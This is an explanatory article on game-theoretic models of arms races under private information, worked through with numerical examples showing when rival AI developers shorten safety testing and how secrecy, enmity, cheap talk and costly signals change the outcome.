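# Formal models of arms races under private information and the incentive to shorten safety testing

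## The decision to cut testing when a rival's progress is hidden

Formal models of arms races under private information use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They describe rivals, usually states or companies, who race to build a powerful and dangerous technology while each knows something the others do not. Older work on arms races mostly concerns how many weapons a state stockpiles, such as missiles, and whether the build-up ends in war. In these models, rivals race to be first with a new technology, and the technology itself can be dangerous because its builder hurried. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call the resulting choice a safety-performance tradeoff, since effort put into making the technology safe does not go into winning. Their examples include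 biological weapons, the first atomic bomb and advanced AI. Much of the tradeoff concerns safety testing, the checks a developer runs on its own system before release.

### One developer's choice

Suppose a developer has a working system and can either test it for three more months or release it now. The developer does not know whether its only rival is a week or two years behind.

In this invented example, the safety level, s, is the probability that the winner's technology works without disaster. It is 0.80 today and would be 0.95 after three more months of tests. A developer gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, the amount a player loses in that case, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (as bad as disaster). Here e is 0.6, and a rival one week behind is assumed to release as soon as it can, at a safety level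 of 0.80.

Releasing now wins the race and is worth 0.80 to the developer. Testing first is worth 0.95 if the rival is two years behind. If the rival is only a week behind, it wins the race while the developer tests, and the developer gets 0.80 × 0.4 = 0.32. If the developer assigns probability q to the rival being close, testing is worth 0.95 − 0.63q, which is less than 0.80 when q is above about 0.24. So a developer that sees a 75 percent chance that the rival is two years behind will still release now, accepting a 20 percent chance of disaster when testing could have reduced it to 5 percent. At an enmity of 0.2, the threshold for q rises to about 0.48.

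That calculation does not include the rival's true position. A developer that believes a rival is close when it is years away is therefore in a perceived race, and will cut the same tests as a developer in a real one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about states, whose decisions follow their perception of the stakes. The standard historical case is the American missile build-up of the late 1950s, which responded to a Soviet lead that did not exist.

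### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

The rival also has a choice to make, so the problem is a game. A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The basic solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no player gains by changing only its own action. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than alone at their favorite. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, so the concept identifies two stable outcomes but doesn't determine which one the friends will reach.

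Now let both developers have a working system today, and let both know it. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. If one tests and the other releases, the one that releases wins. With the numbers above and an enmity of 0.6, the payoffs (developer first, rival second) are:

| Enmity 0.6 | Rival tests | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | 0.665, 0.665 | 0.32, 0.80 |
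| **Developer releases now** | 0.80, 0.32 | 0.56, 0.56 |

Releasing has a higher payoff than testing whatever the rival does: 0.80 against 0.665 if the rival tests, and 0.56 against 0.32 if it does not. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which the only equilibrium is for both to release, although both would be better off if both tested.

Lower the enmity to 0.2, change nothing else, and the game is different:

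| Enmity 0.2 | Rival tests | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | 0.855, 0.855 | 0.64, 0.80 |
| **Developer releases now** | 0.80, 0.64 | 0.72, 0.72 |

Cutting tests is now the better choice only if the rival cuts them too. It is an equilibrium for both to test, and also for both to release without testing. Economists call this an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) retells Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, in which the hunters all eat well if they work together to trap the stag. With these safety levels, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when enmity falls below about 0.32. The same change happens if enmity stays at 0.6 but untested releases become more dangerous, so that they are safe only 60 percent of the time.

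The difference matters for any restraint agreement, an undertaking by rivals to slow, stop or test to an agreed standard. In the prisoner's dilemma a promise to test is worthless without a penalty, since each side does best by breaking it. A penalty of more than 0.135 for early release would turn the first table into an assurance game, and one of more than 0.24 would make testing the better choice whatever the rival did. In the assurance game no penalty is necessary, but each side must be confident enough in the other. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield give the condition in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019): cooperate if the expected payoff from cooperating, weighted by the probability p that the other side cooperates, exceeds the expected payoff from defecting. For the second table that means

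0.855p + 0.64(1 − p) > 0.80p + 0.72(1 − p),

which holds when p is above about 0.59. A developer that thinks its rival slightly more likely than not to keep testing will still release.

Much of the dispute over which game AI developers are playing is about what to count as a payoff. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. The formula has no term for disaster, so safety falls to the minimum. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accounts for disaster. It argues that a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) risks war, loss of control and the undoing of democratic government at home, so a state that believed its rival would hold back would hold back too. Its illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a race, 2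 for racing alone and 0 for restraint alone (the numbers fit the argument only if the column player's payoff is read first). With these payoffs, a state needs only 11 percent confidence in its rival's restraint to hold back itself. The paper adds that the argument survives if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. Both equilibria do still exist in that case, but the required confidence can rise steeply, as the 59 percent above shows.

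A firm's best choice may change over the course of a race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms whose technology grows more dangerous as it advances. While the risk is low relative to the profit from going further, each firm continues whatever the other does. Once the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. The paper opens with remarks from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favored a pause if every competitor paused. Those preferences match an assurance game, though public remarks are weak evidence of what a firm actually prefers. Roussel and colleagues, in a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, add an asymmetric case in which the leader prefers to pause and the laggard prefers to use the opportunity to race.

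### What a developer may not know

Both tables assume that each side knows the other's position and payoffs. In the late 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi developed a way to model players who lack this information. He treated each player as one of several types. A type, in Econlib's summary, is a set of preferences together with the probabilities the player gives to the other players' types. In the race models, a type is usually a single characteristic that only the player knows, drawn at random from a distribution, called the prior, that both sides know. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of rules, one for each type, under which no type gains by changing its action, given its beliefs about the rival's type.

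In a small example, enmity is again 0.6, and each developer is either ready (it has a working system today) or two years away. Each is ready with probability p and knows only its own type. A developer two years away has nothing to release, so a rule only needs to specify what a ready developer does.

- If the rival's rule is to test when ready, releasing is worth 0.80 and testing 0.95 − 0.285p.
- If the rival's rule is to release when ready, releasing is worth 0.80 − 0.24p and testing 0.95 − 0.63p.

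Testing is the better reply to both rules when p is below about 0.38, and releasing is the better reply to both when p is above about 0.53. Between those values, each developer does best by copying the other, so either rule is an equilibrium if both follow it.

Secrecy can lead to more testing or less. At p = 0.3, two ready developers both test, but if each learned that the other was ready, they would be in the prisoner's dilemma and both would release without testing. At p = 0.6, a developer whose rival is two years away skips its tests and gains nothing by it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find both effects in a much fuller model, which builds on one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016.

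A rival can conceal its motives and its current conduct as well as its capability. Its motives include how much it would mind losing and whether it would ever reciprocate restraint. Fudenberg and Koh include a type of firm that never stops, and they use "trust" for the belief that the rival is not of that type. Current conduct means whether the rival has slowed down. In their model, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay.

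Knowing one of these does not settle the others. A developer might estimate a rival's capability well from its products and have a fair idea of its motives, but not know whether it stopped training last month. In practice, capability and conduct are hard to separate because AI companies have systems they have not released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models the lag between developing a system and releasing it, and shows that a longer lag makes breaking a slowdown more attractive, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

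When players move in sequence, they can learn about each other from their actions. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium extends Bayesian equilibrium to these games. It requires each player to act optimally given its beliefs and to update those beliefs where possible by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence. Suppose two developers are both ready to release, and both know this. The first has an enmity of 0.2, which the second knows. The first thinks the second's enmity is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. That 50 percent chance is below the 59 percent the first would need to delay release, so it releases.

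Suppose the rival can first publicly cancel a large order of computer chips, which lowers its payoff by 0.10 if its enmity is low and by 0.30 if its enmity is high and it badly wanted the chips. In one equilibrium, the low-enmity rival cancels, the developer infers which type it faces, and both test. The rival then gets 0.755, more than the 0.72 it would get if both released. A high-enmity rival that cancelled to pretend it had low enmity would get 0.50, less than the 0.56 it gets without cancelling. If cancelling lowered either type's payoff by only 0.10, the high-enmity rival would get 0.70 by pretending, so it would cancel too, and the developer could not infer the rival's type from the cancellation.

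### Testing one's own system and checking on a rival

Writers on AI use "verification" for two activities. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* uses it for people's ability to check what AI systems produce, which is close to safety testing. Roussel and colleagues use it for checking that states are keeping an agreement, and they note that without such checks a moratorium could fail even if it were in every state's interest. Here, "compliance verification" refers to the second activity.

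A developer learns about its own system from safety testing and about its rival's conduct from compliance verification. It could have excellent tests and still skip them because it cannot see whether its rival is testing. Inspectors could also confirm that both developers had completed an agreed three months of testing, even if the tests were too weak to find the fault.

### Kinds of evidence

Theorems are the most exact evidence on these questions, but their conclusions depend on their assumptions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that players can be more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities than when they do not. Their model assumes that the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow luck to affect who wins, and the result reverses over much of the parameter range. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers against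 relying too heavily on any specific model, including their own.

Experiments can show whether people behave as the equilibria predict. In one of the first, in early 1950, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) is much closer to the subject. It had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development and faster, unsafe development. The experiment varied the size of the risk but kept the competition fixed, so it can isolate the effect of risk but not of competition. A setback in the game also harms only the player who took the risk, whereas a disaster in most of the models harms everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has language models play the same game, so its results are only indirect evidence about the companies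 that build them.

War games give up that control in exchange for realism, and their players can take actions that a two-by-two table leaves out. In one simulation that Katzke and Futerman cite, the runners-up in a race for advanced AI regularly resorted to direct military conflict. This is good evidence that the tables omit an important action, but we can't reliably infer from it how often real governments would take that action.

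Field cases involve real stakes and secrecy, but nobody observes the safety level a government chose, or what it would have chosen had it known more. Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four historical races by whether capabilities were public and whether the gap was large, and each case matches their model's prediction. The cases are illustrations, with only one for each combination, so they show that the model can describe such races but are a weak test of whether another explanation would fit as well.

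## Models of uncertainty about a rival's motives

Even in an assurance game, a developer may shorten its safety tests because it doubts its rival's motives and fears the rival may want to win badly enough to shorten its own tests against any opponent. Economists and political scientists first studied this kind of doubt in arms races, and found that a very small doubt can be enough to make everybody arm.

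The idea goes back to Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which asked whether a small chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side's fear feeds the other's, even if both sides are rational. Schelling later gave the example of a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the homeowner is about to, and the homeowner knows that. Preemption, or acting early for fear that the other side will act first, can therefore happen even when neither side wants a fight.

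Jervis described a similar trap among states, which he called the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony. Jervis thought states fell into the trap partly because they did not understand it. Baliga and Sjöström show in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) that states that understand it perfectly can also fall into it if neither knows the other's motives.

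### How a few aggressive types start a race

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two governments decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Building has a cost, c, which includes money, politics and conscience. Each government knows only its own cost, and this cost is its type. A government that builds alone gains g from being ahead, and a government that is alone in not building loses d. The payoffs to one government are:

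| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **Government builds** | −c | g − c |
| **Government does not build** | −d | 0 |

The loss d is larger than any possible cost, so every government would rather build than be the only one without the weapon. A government whose cost is above g likes mutual restraint best, as in an assurance game, while one whose cost is below g builds regardless of what its rival does.

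Suppose a government thinks its rival will build with probability p. Building is then worth (1 − p)g − c on average, and not building is worth −pd. Building is better when

c < (1 − p)g + pd.

The right-hand side is a cutoff, and a government builds if its cost is below it. The cutoff rises with p because d is larger than g.

Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with g = 0.1 and d = 1.2. The cutoff is then 0.1 + 1.1p. A government with a cost below 0.1 would build even if it were sure its rival would hold back, and one government in ten has a cost that low. Each side knows this, so p is at least 0.1 and the cutoff is at least 0.21. At least 21 percent of types therefore build, which raises the cutoff to at least 0.331. Repeating this step gives 0.464, 0.611, 0.772, 0.949 and then a value above 1, so every type builds. Each government reasons through these steps before either has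 acted. Both then build, although there was an 81 percent chance that both would have most preferred that neither did.

Making the aggressive types rarer does not help here. If g is 0.001, only one government in a thousand builds regardless, and the cutoff still passes 1, after 30 rounds. What matters is whether there are enough types just above each cutoff to push up the next one. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition:

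F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c,

where F(c) is the share of types with costs below c. The left-hand side is what a government with cost c expects to lose by holding back if every type with a lower cost builds. If that is always at least as large as the cost of building, nothing stops the contagion, and the only Bayesian Nash equilibrium is for every type to build. This is true for any g above zero.

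The condition fails when low-cost types are scarce enough. Suppose F(c) = c², again with g = 0.1 and d = 1.2, so that 1 percent of types build regardless. The cutoff rises from 0.1 to 0.111 and settles near 0.114, and only 1.3 percent of types build. Universal building is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one. If costs were evenly spread and the same 1 percent built regardless, every type would build. The condition also fails when each side's cost is almost certain to lie close to some known value. The contagion therefore requires substantial uncertainty about the rival's cost, as well as a few types who would build regardless.

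Knowing one side's motives is enough to make restraint possible. In the example with evenly spread costs, suppose everyone knows that one government's cost is 0.5. If its rival builds only when the rival's own cost is below 0.1, the government would build only if its cost were below 0.21, so it holds back. A rival with a cost above 0.1 then has no reason to build either.

Restraint also becomes easier when being the only one unarmed is less disastrous. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else, and the example is consistent with this. If d is 0.8 instead of 1.2, the cutoff stops at 0.333 and two-thirds of types hold back. (Some of them would hold back even if their rival armed, a case Baliga and Sjöström exclude.) Jervis cites the American debate over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had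 enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. They disagreed about d, so a better understanding of Soviet motives would not have settled the debate.

All of this assumes that each side becomes more willing to arm when it expects the other to arm, but an aggressive rival can also frighten a player into backing down. Using a later bargaining model in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) find that aggression encourages aggression when conflict does little damage and moving first is a large advantage. Otherwise, one side's aggression discourages the other's, and no such spiral occurs.

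### Why cheap talk can work

Suppose the two governments can talk before they decide whether to build. Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and bind nobody. Such talk seems useless here because every government, whatever it plans to do itself, wants its rival not to build, and so seems to have a reason to send the most soothing message. Baliga and Sjöström prove that under the obvious scheme, in which aggressive types say "hawk" and peaceful types say "dove", every type still builds.

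Their solution is for the most aggressive and the most peaceful types to say the same thing. Governments with very low costs and governments with high costs both say "dove", while a band in between says "hawk". The messages then lead to these actions:

- After two hawks, neither government builds.
- After one hawk and one dove, both build.
- After two doves, a high-cost government holds back and a low-cost one builds.

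A low-cost government will build anyway, so it wants its rival to hold back, and it poses as a dove because that is the best way to achieve this. A high-cost government says "dove" because saying "hawk" would lead it into arms races, and it accepts some risk that a rival that also says "dove" is lying. Governments with intermediate costs care most about matching what their rival does, and they say "hawk" because this lets them find out for certain what the rival will do.

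Removing those governments from the group that sends the dove message also stops the contagion. The contagion can continue only if there are types just above every cutoff, and after two dove messages no types remain in the cost range of the governments that send the hawk message. It therefore spreads through the low-cost doves but no further.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of any arming can be made arbitrarily close to zero if the types that always build are rare enough. With evenly spread costs, d = 1.2 and g = 0.01, the hawks in their equilibrium are the types with costs between about 0.153 and 0.205. The chance that both governments build falls from 100 percent to about 12 percent, and the chance that neither builds is about 63 percent. In the other 24 percent of cases, a false dove builds against a rival that trusted it. No cheap-talk equilibrium can rule out this outcome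 unless a race is certain. If only one government in ten thousand always builds, both hold back about 95 percent of the time. In the original example, where one in ten always builds, no equilibrium of this form exists, because g has to be below about 0.08.

The incentive to choose one message over another is also weak. At g = 0.01, a government with a cost of 0.18 expects to lose 0.171 by saying "hawk" and 0.172 by its best alternative. A real government seems unlikely to base its diplomacy on so small a difference. There is also always an equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages, and there is another informative equilibrium in which both hold back only about half the time.

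Talk would fail completely if both sides knew they were in a prisoner's dilemma, or if striking first brought a large advantage. If the danger comes from false alarms, as in Schelling's own formal model, statements about motives do not fix the faulty warning system that causes them.

Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the messages with naval diplomacy. In 1912 Britain tried to head off a battleship race, and Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year. Germany took a hawkish line and the race continued. In 1935 Hitler, a very aggressive type posing as a dove, agreed to limit his fleet to 35 percent of Britain's but did not intend to comply. These cases fit the model only loosely, because with three groups of types and two messages, most outcomes match some pair of types, and Hitler's type is clear only from what he did afterwards.

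### Spirals and costly reassurance

The political scientist Andrew Kydd used fewer types in his 1997 spiral model. As Baliga and Sjöström summarize it, a state is either greedy and wants war, or a security seeker and wants peace. If greedy states are rare enough, security seekers have no reason to arm. The contagion described above does not occur, because there are no intermediate types to spread it. However, if one state arms, the other can draw a conclusion about its motives.

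How much trust does a security seeker need? Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, use these payoffs for Kydd's later work on reassurance:

| | Both cooperate | Only the rival cooperates | Neither cooperates | Only this state cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security seeker** | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Greedy state** | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

A greedy state never cooperates if the game is played once. Trust, t, is the probability that the rival is a security seeker. If security seekers cooperate, cooperating is worth 2t − (1 − t) = 3t − 1 and defecting is worth t, so a security seeker cooperates when t is at least one half.

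An invented example shows how a spiral can start from there between two security seekers, even when both reason soundly. Trust is 0.7, so both are willing to cooperate. One of them then builds some weapons because of a scare at home. Suppose greedy states always build in such a period and security seekers do so 40 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the other state's trust falls to 0.28/0.58, or about 0.48. That is just too low for cooperation, so it arms, which gives the first state a reason to lower its own trust.

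The central result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) is that trustworthy players can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. These signals include cutting military spending, passing up an easy gain or investing in weapons that are only good for defense. Cheap talk could not provide the same reassurance in the two-type game, because a greedy state would say whatever a security seeker says and there is no middle group that would rather be matched than trusted. Yoder and Haynes mention a 2013 model by Acharya and Ramsay in which players can send only costless messages. Acharya and Ramsay interpret it as support for the pessimists.

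In Kydd's game the two states play twice. The first round has the same payoffs as the second, multiplied by a number α that measures how much is at stake. Suppose security seekers cooperate in the first round and greedy states do not, and a security seeker cooperates in the second round only with a state that cooperated in the first. Two conditions have to hold:

- A greedy state must not want to fake. Defecting at once is worth 2αt. Faking is worth α(2t − 1) in the first round and 2t in the second, when it betrays a trusting rival. Faking does not pay if α is at least 2t.
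- A security seeker must be willing to take the risk. Cooperating is worth α(3t − 1) + 2t and defecting is worth αt. If t is below one half, cooperating pays when α is at most 2t/(1 − 2t).

At a trust of 0.3, any α between 0.6 and 1.5 works. At 0.1 the range is 0.20 to 0.25, and at 0.01 it is 0.0200 to 0.0204. Kydd concluded that security seekers can find a suitable signal "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", and the arithmetic is consistent with this for any trust above zero. But at low trust, the two sides could choose the right stakes only if they agreed almost exactly on how much they distrust each other. His critics among the offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another, say that such a balance rarely exists in practice. Yoder and Haynes tested the game on students and also found that low initial trust was an obstacle.

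At a high trust level of 0.6, a greedy state will behave well in the first round unless that round matters at least 1.2 times as much as the second. A good record on small matters is therefore weak evidence of what a rival will do when the stakes are high.

### From arming to cutting tests

When the model is applied to developers, "build" becomes "cut testing". Here c is the loss a developer expects from releasing a system it has not fully tested, g is the benefit of releasing while a rival is still testing, and d is the loss from testing while a rival releases. A few developers who would cut testing whatever their rivals did could then lead all the others to cut it too.

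The arms-race model applies only loosely to safety testing, because the harm falls on different parties. A new weapon threatens the rival, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that a disaster caused by skipped tests harms all sides equally. The contagion argument therefore has to be derived again for shared harm.

Suppose the two ready developers from the earlier tables each have a private level of enmity, spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, so that the average is 0.2, as in the assurance game. The 21 percent of developers with enmity above about 0.32 cut their tests whatever the rival does. Once the others allow for this, the share that cuts rises to 36 percent. Each further round of this reasoning raises the share, to 46 percent, then 54, and so on until every developer with any enmity cuts its tests. If enmity only ranges up to 0.35, the contagion stops when about 62 percent cut. The contagion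 therefore still occurs after the change, though in this version it can stop partway.

Shared harm is the only reason anyone tests in this example. If a disaster harmed only the loser of the race, every developer would cut its tests whatever its rival did. But shared harm also makes a developer's restraint depend on its rival's. A developer that cuts tests against a careful rival raises the chance of disaster from 5 percent to 20 percent. If the rival is cutting tests, the chance is 20 percent whatever the developer does, because an untested system wins either way. A developer that tests then gives up the race without making anyone safer. This effect would be weaker if both systems were released, since a second untested system would add some risk. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the cost of building is the same whatever the rival does, which they acknowledge limits the model's generality.

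Baliga and Sjöström also treat the two sides' costs as independent, so a government learns nothing about its rival from its own cost. This assumption fits developers less well, because much of the cost of cutting tests comes from how dangerous the technology is, which is roughly the same for both. A developer that gets an alarming test result therefore also learns something about the risk its rival faces, although the rival may not know it yet. Baliga and Sjöström expect their result to hold with a common element like this if the sides still differ enough in other ways.

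The remedies are harder to apply to safety testing. The theorem on cheap talk holds only if the types that always cut testing are very rare, and 21 percent is far too many. Kydd's reassurance works only if each side can see what the other did in the first round. A shipyard is hard to hide, but outsiders can hardly tell a skipped test from a completed one, and a developer may have reasons to conceal how far along it is. A developer that wants to reassure its rival would therefore need to have its testing verified or make a sacrifice the rival can see, like the canceled chip order in the earlier example.

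## One-shot models of how much safety to give up

The governments in Baliga and Sjöström's model know what their rivals could build but not how much they want to build it. In a race to a new technology, a developer can often assume that its rival wants to win but does not know how close the rival is. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gave the standard model of this situation. Each team chooses once, at the same time as the others, and can pick any safety level between 0 and 1 instead of just testing or not testing. The model's warning about knowing a rival's capability depends on the assumption that luck plays no part, and on some of the other assumptions too.

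### A race decided by capability minus safety

In the model, n teams compete. Each team's capability, x, is drawn independently at random between 0 and the capability spread, μ, with every value equally likely. A team with safety level s scores x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster. All teams have the same enmity, e, and a team's payoff is again 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster.

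Going from full safety to none adds exactly one point to a team's score, so μ determines how much capability matters relative to reducing safety. If μ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest team with full safety by dropping all of its own. If μ is 5, an average team loses to the strongest team with full safety even if it drops all of its own.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge. Suppose first that no team knows any capability, not even its own. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team cut its safety by a small amount, ε. If it was going to win anyway, its technology is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n on average. But its chance of winning also rises by ε/μ. Winning gives it s instead of the (1 − e)s it would get from a rival's win, so the extra chance is worth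 εes/μ. The cost and the benefit are equal when

s = μ/(en).

If μ is larger than en, every team chooses full safety. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to not knowing their own capability, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

Now let each team know its own capability and nobody else's. Safety becomes a rule, s(x), and in equilibrium a stronger team always ends up with a higher score. With two teams, a team of capability x therefore wins with probability x/μ, and cutting safety by ε costs it εx/μ. Rivals' scores rise with their capability at a rate of 1 − s′, where s′ is the slope of the rule, so the cut lets the team overtake rivals up to ε/(1 − s′) stronger than itself. The benefit is worth εes/((1 − s′)μ). Setting the two equal gives es = x(1 − s′), and the solution is

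s(x) = x/(1 + e).

Weaker teams therefore take more risk. If e is 1 and μ is 2, a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.1, and a team with a capability of 1.8 chooses 0.9. Cutting safety adds risk only if the team that does it wins, which happens one time in ten for the weak team and nine times in ten for the strong one.

The last case is public information, in which everyone knows every capability. Only the top two teams matter, and Δ is the gap between them. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up has to drop below s − Δ, so winning is worth less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up has no reason to challenge if es is no larger than Δ, and the leader picks the highest safety level that keeps it from challenging:

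s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

Here the danger comes from rivals being close in capability, whether they are strong or weak, because a leader can test without risking its lead only if it is far ahead.

The risk of disaster is the average of 1 − s over all the possible draws of capability. Writing k for 1 + e(n − 1), the results for n teams are:

| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Risk of disaster |
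|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ ≥ en |
| Only their own | x/k | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k), or kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) if μ ≥ k |
| All capabilities | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), or 1 − [μⁿ⁺¹ − (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹]/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) if μ ≥ e |

Two races between two teams show how the ranking can change:

| Risk of disaster | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown capabilities | 0 | 0 |
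| Private information | 0.333 | 0.556 |
| Public information | 0.417 | 0.417 |

### Why secrecy helps in one race and hurts in the other

Private information is safer than public information when e is 1 and μ is 2, but more dangerous when both are half as large. In both races, the risk is lowest when capabilities are unknown. The risks under unknown and public capabilities depend only on the ratio e/μ, so they don't change when halving both values leaves that ratio at 0.5. The risk under private information depends on (1 + e)/μ, which rises from 1 to 1.5. In the race with the smaller μ, even the strongest possible team has a capability of only 1 and chooses a safety level of 0.67.

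The private risk is also surprising when enmity is very low. With μ at 1 and enmity close to 0, the risk is still 0.333, even though the teams hardly care who wins. The rule is then roughly s = x, so every team has almost the same score. A team that tested a little more would fall behind all its rivals, including weaker ones that test less, and would only let a more careless team win. This could not happen if a team with a slightly lower score still had a good chance of winning.

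When capability matters a lot, secrecy is clearly safer than public information. Under private information, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires all n teams to be weak, and the probability of that falls as 1/μⁿ. Under public information, the winner can be dangerous if the top two teams are close in capability, and the probability of that falls only as 1/μ. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a spread of 5, the risk is 0.030 under private information and 0.097 under public information.

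Teams would often be better off knowing less. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the public-information case, gives a team's expected payoff as the average safety level multiplied by 1/n + (n − 1)(1 − e)/n. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, each team's expected payoff is 0.5 if capabilities are unknown, 0.333 if they are private and 0.292 if they are public. But if one team could secretly learn its own capability while its rival learned nothing and kept to full safety, it could raise its payoff from 0.5 to about 0.52 by cutting its tests if it turned out to be weak. Each team therefore has a reason to learn its own capability, although both are worse off if both do.

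Based on these results, Armstrong and colleagues cautiously suggested encouraging teams to share information when capability spread and enmity are both low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They also noted that secrecy can hinder trust, which makes agreements harder to reach. Lower enmity and a larger capability spread each reduce the risk in all three cases. Armstrong and colleagues thought funders could influence the spread by favoring lines of research in which cutting corners brings little advantage.

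### A leader that misjudges the gap

None of the three cases includes a perceived race. Under public information the teams know the true gap, and under private information they are at least right about the odds. But the public-information rule shows what a mistake would do. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8 if it knows the gap. If it believes the gap is only 0.2, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 20 percent to 80 percent, even though it would have won at either safety level.

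The opposite mistake, overestimating a lead, is even worse here. A leader that is 0.2 ahead but believes it is 0.8 ahead keeps its safety at 0.8, while its rival, which expects a close race, cuts its safety to zero. The rival wins, and disaster is certain. A campaign to convince developers that nobody is close behind them would therefore be dangerous if the claim were false, at least in a race where the higher score always wins.

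### Adding more teams

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous in this model, but not always. The table compares two and five teams with an enmity of 0.5:

| Risk of disaster | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown capabilities | 0 | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| Private information | 0.556 | 0.722 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| Public information | 0.417 | 0.672 | 0.097 | 0.219 |

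Under private information, an extra team has two opposing effects on risk. Each team cuts its safety further because it has more rivals to beat, but the winner is also likely to be stronger, since it is the best of a larger group, and strong teams are careful. With these numbers, the second effect is larger once μ is above about 3.8, where the risk is already low. Under public information, an extra team brings no such benefit, because a larger group makes it more likely that the top two teams are close in strength.

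Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge. Splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and someone would have to make sure that the separated teams did not remember each other's capabilities.

### Adding luck

The assumption that the highest score always wins is a strong one. In a technology race a lagging team can get lucky, or a leading one can miss something. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that Soviet scientists had already discovered that graphite could slow neutrons, but failed to apply it to their nuclear program, and Enrico Fermi used it first. In their journal article they keep the rest of the 2016 model, with two players, and let luck into the contest. If k is a player's performance, x − s, then player i beats player j with probability

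1/(1 + exp(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ))).

Here m is decisiveness, or how likely a small performance lead is to win the race. At m = 0, both sides are equally likely to win. A lead of 0.1 wins about 52 percent of the time when m is 1, 65 percent when it is 6 and 88 percent when it is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2016 model.

Luck matters most when the players know they are close. If two players know they are exactly level, both cut their safety to zero when luck plays no part. With luck, a player that cuts its safety s by ε raises its chance of winning by only mε/4. At enmity e, that increase is worth mesε/4, while the reduced safety lowers the player's expected payoff by ε/2. Both players therefore choose s = 2/(me), or full safety if that is above 1. At an enmity of 0.9, they choose a safety level of 0.37 when m is 6, and they test fully when m is below about 2.2.

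A leader that misjudges the gap also does less damage when luck affects the race. With an enmity of 1 and m at 6, solving the two players' conditions numerically gives a safety level of 0.79 for a leader that is 0.8 ahead and 0.41 for one that believes it is 0.2 ahead, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 without luck.

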